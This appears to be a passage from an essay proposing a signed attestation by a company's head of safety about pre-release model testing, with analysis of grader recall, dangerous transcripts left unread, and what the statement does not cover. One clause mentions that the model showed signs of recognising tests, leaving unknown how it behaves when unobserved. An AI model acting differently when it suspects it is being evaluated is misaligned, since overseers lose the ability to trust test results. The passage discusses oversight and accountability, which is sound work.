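> 6. An outside evaluator chose 50 of the unflagged transcripts at random. I read them and found nothing dangerous.
> 7. The model showed signs of recognising some tests. I do not know how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.
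> 8. I asked everyone who ran the tests whether they knew of a result, incident or objection that the report leaves out. Annex C contains their signed answers.
> 9. Annex D lists every request I received to change, shorten or hurry this work.
> 10. I know of nothing else that would make the report misleading.

The reading takes about 39 hours, or one working week. Each clause concerns something she did, saw or knows, so if one is false, she either lied or failed to check something she could have checked. The last clause would be weak on its own, like an executive's "based on my knowledge", but the earlier ones make it hard for her to stay ignorant.

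An outsider can also use the figures to estimate how many dangerous transcripts she missed. If the grader catches 80 per cent of them and she confirmed 16, there were probably about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 in all, which leaves about four that nobody has read. Because the grader's trial was small, the number unread could plausibly be from two to eight.

The statement does not say that the model is safe. It does not cover kinds of misbehaviour that neither the staff nor the grader thought to look for, or what the model will do after the company connects it to new tools. A member of staff could lie in Annex C, although the false claim would then carry his signature. The head of safety could still sign every clause even if the company's framework required the wrong tests.

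She also gives no reason for thinking that 16 dangerous results, and perhaps eight more that nobody has read, are few enough to release the model. She only implies that they are, by not using her veto. A legislature that wanted a written reason would have to ask for it separately, from her or from the chief executive, and that statement would be a judgement that careful people could dispute.
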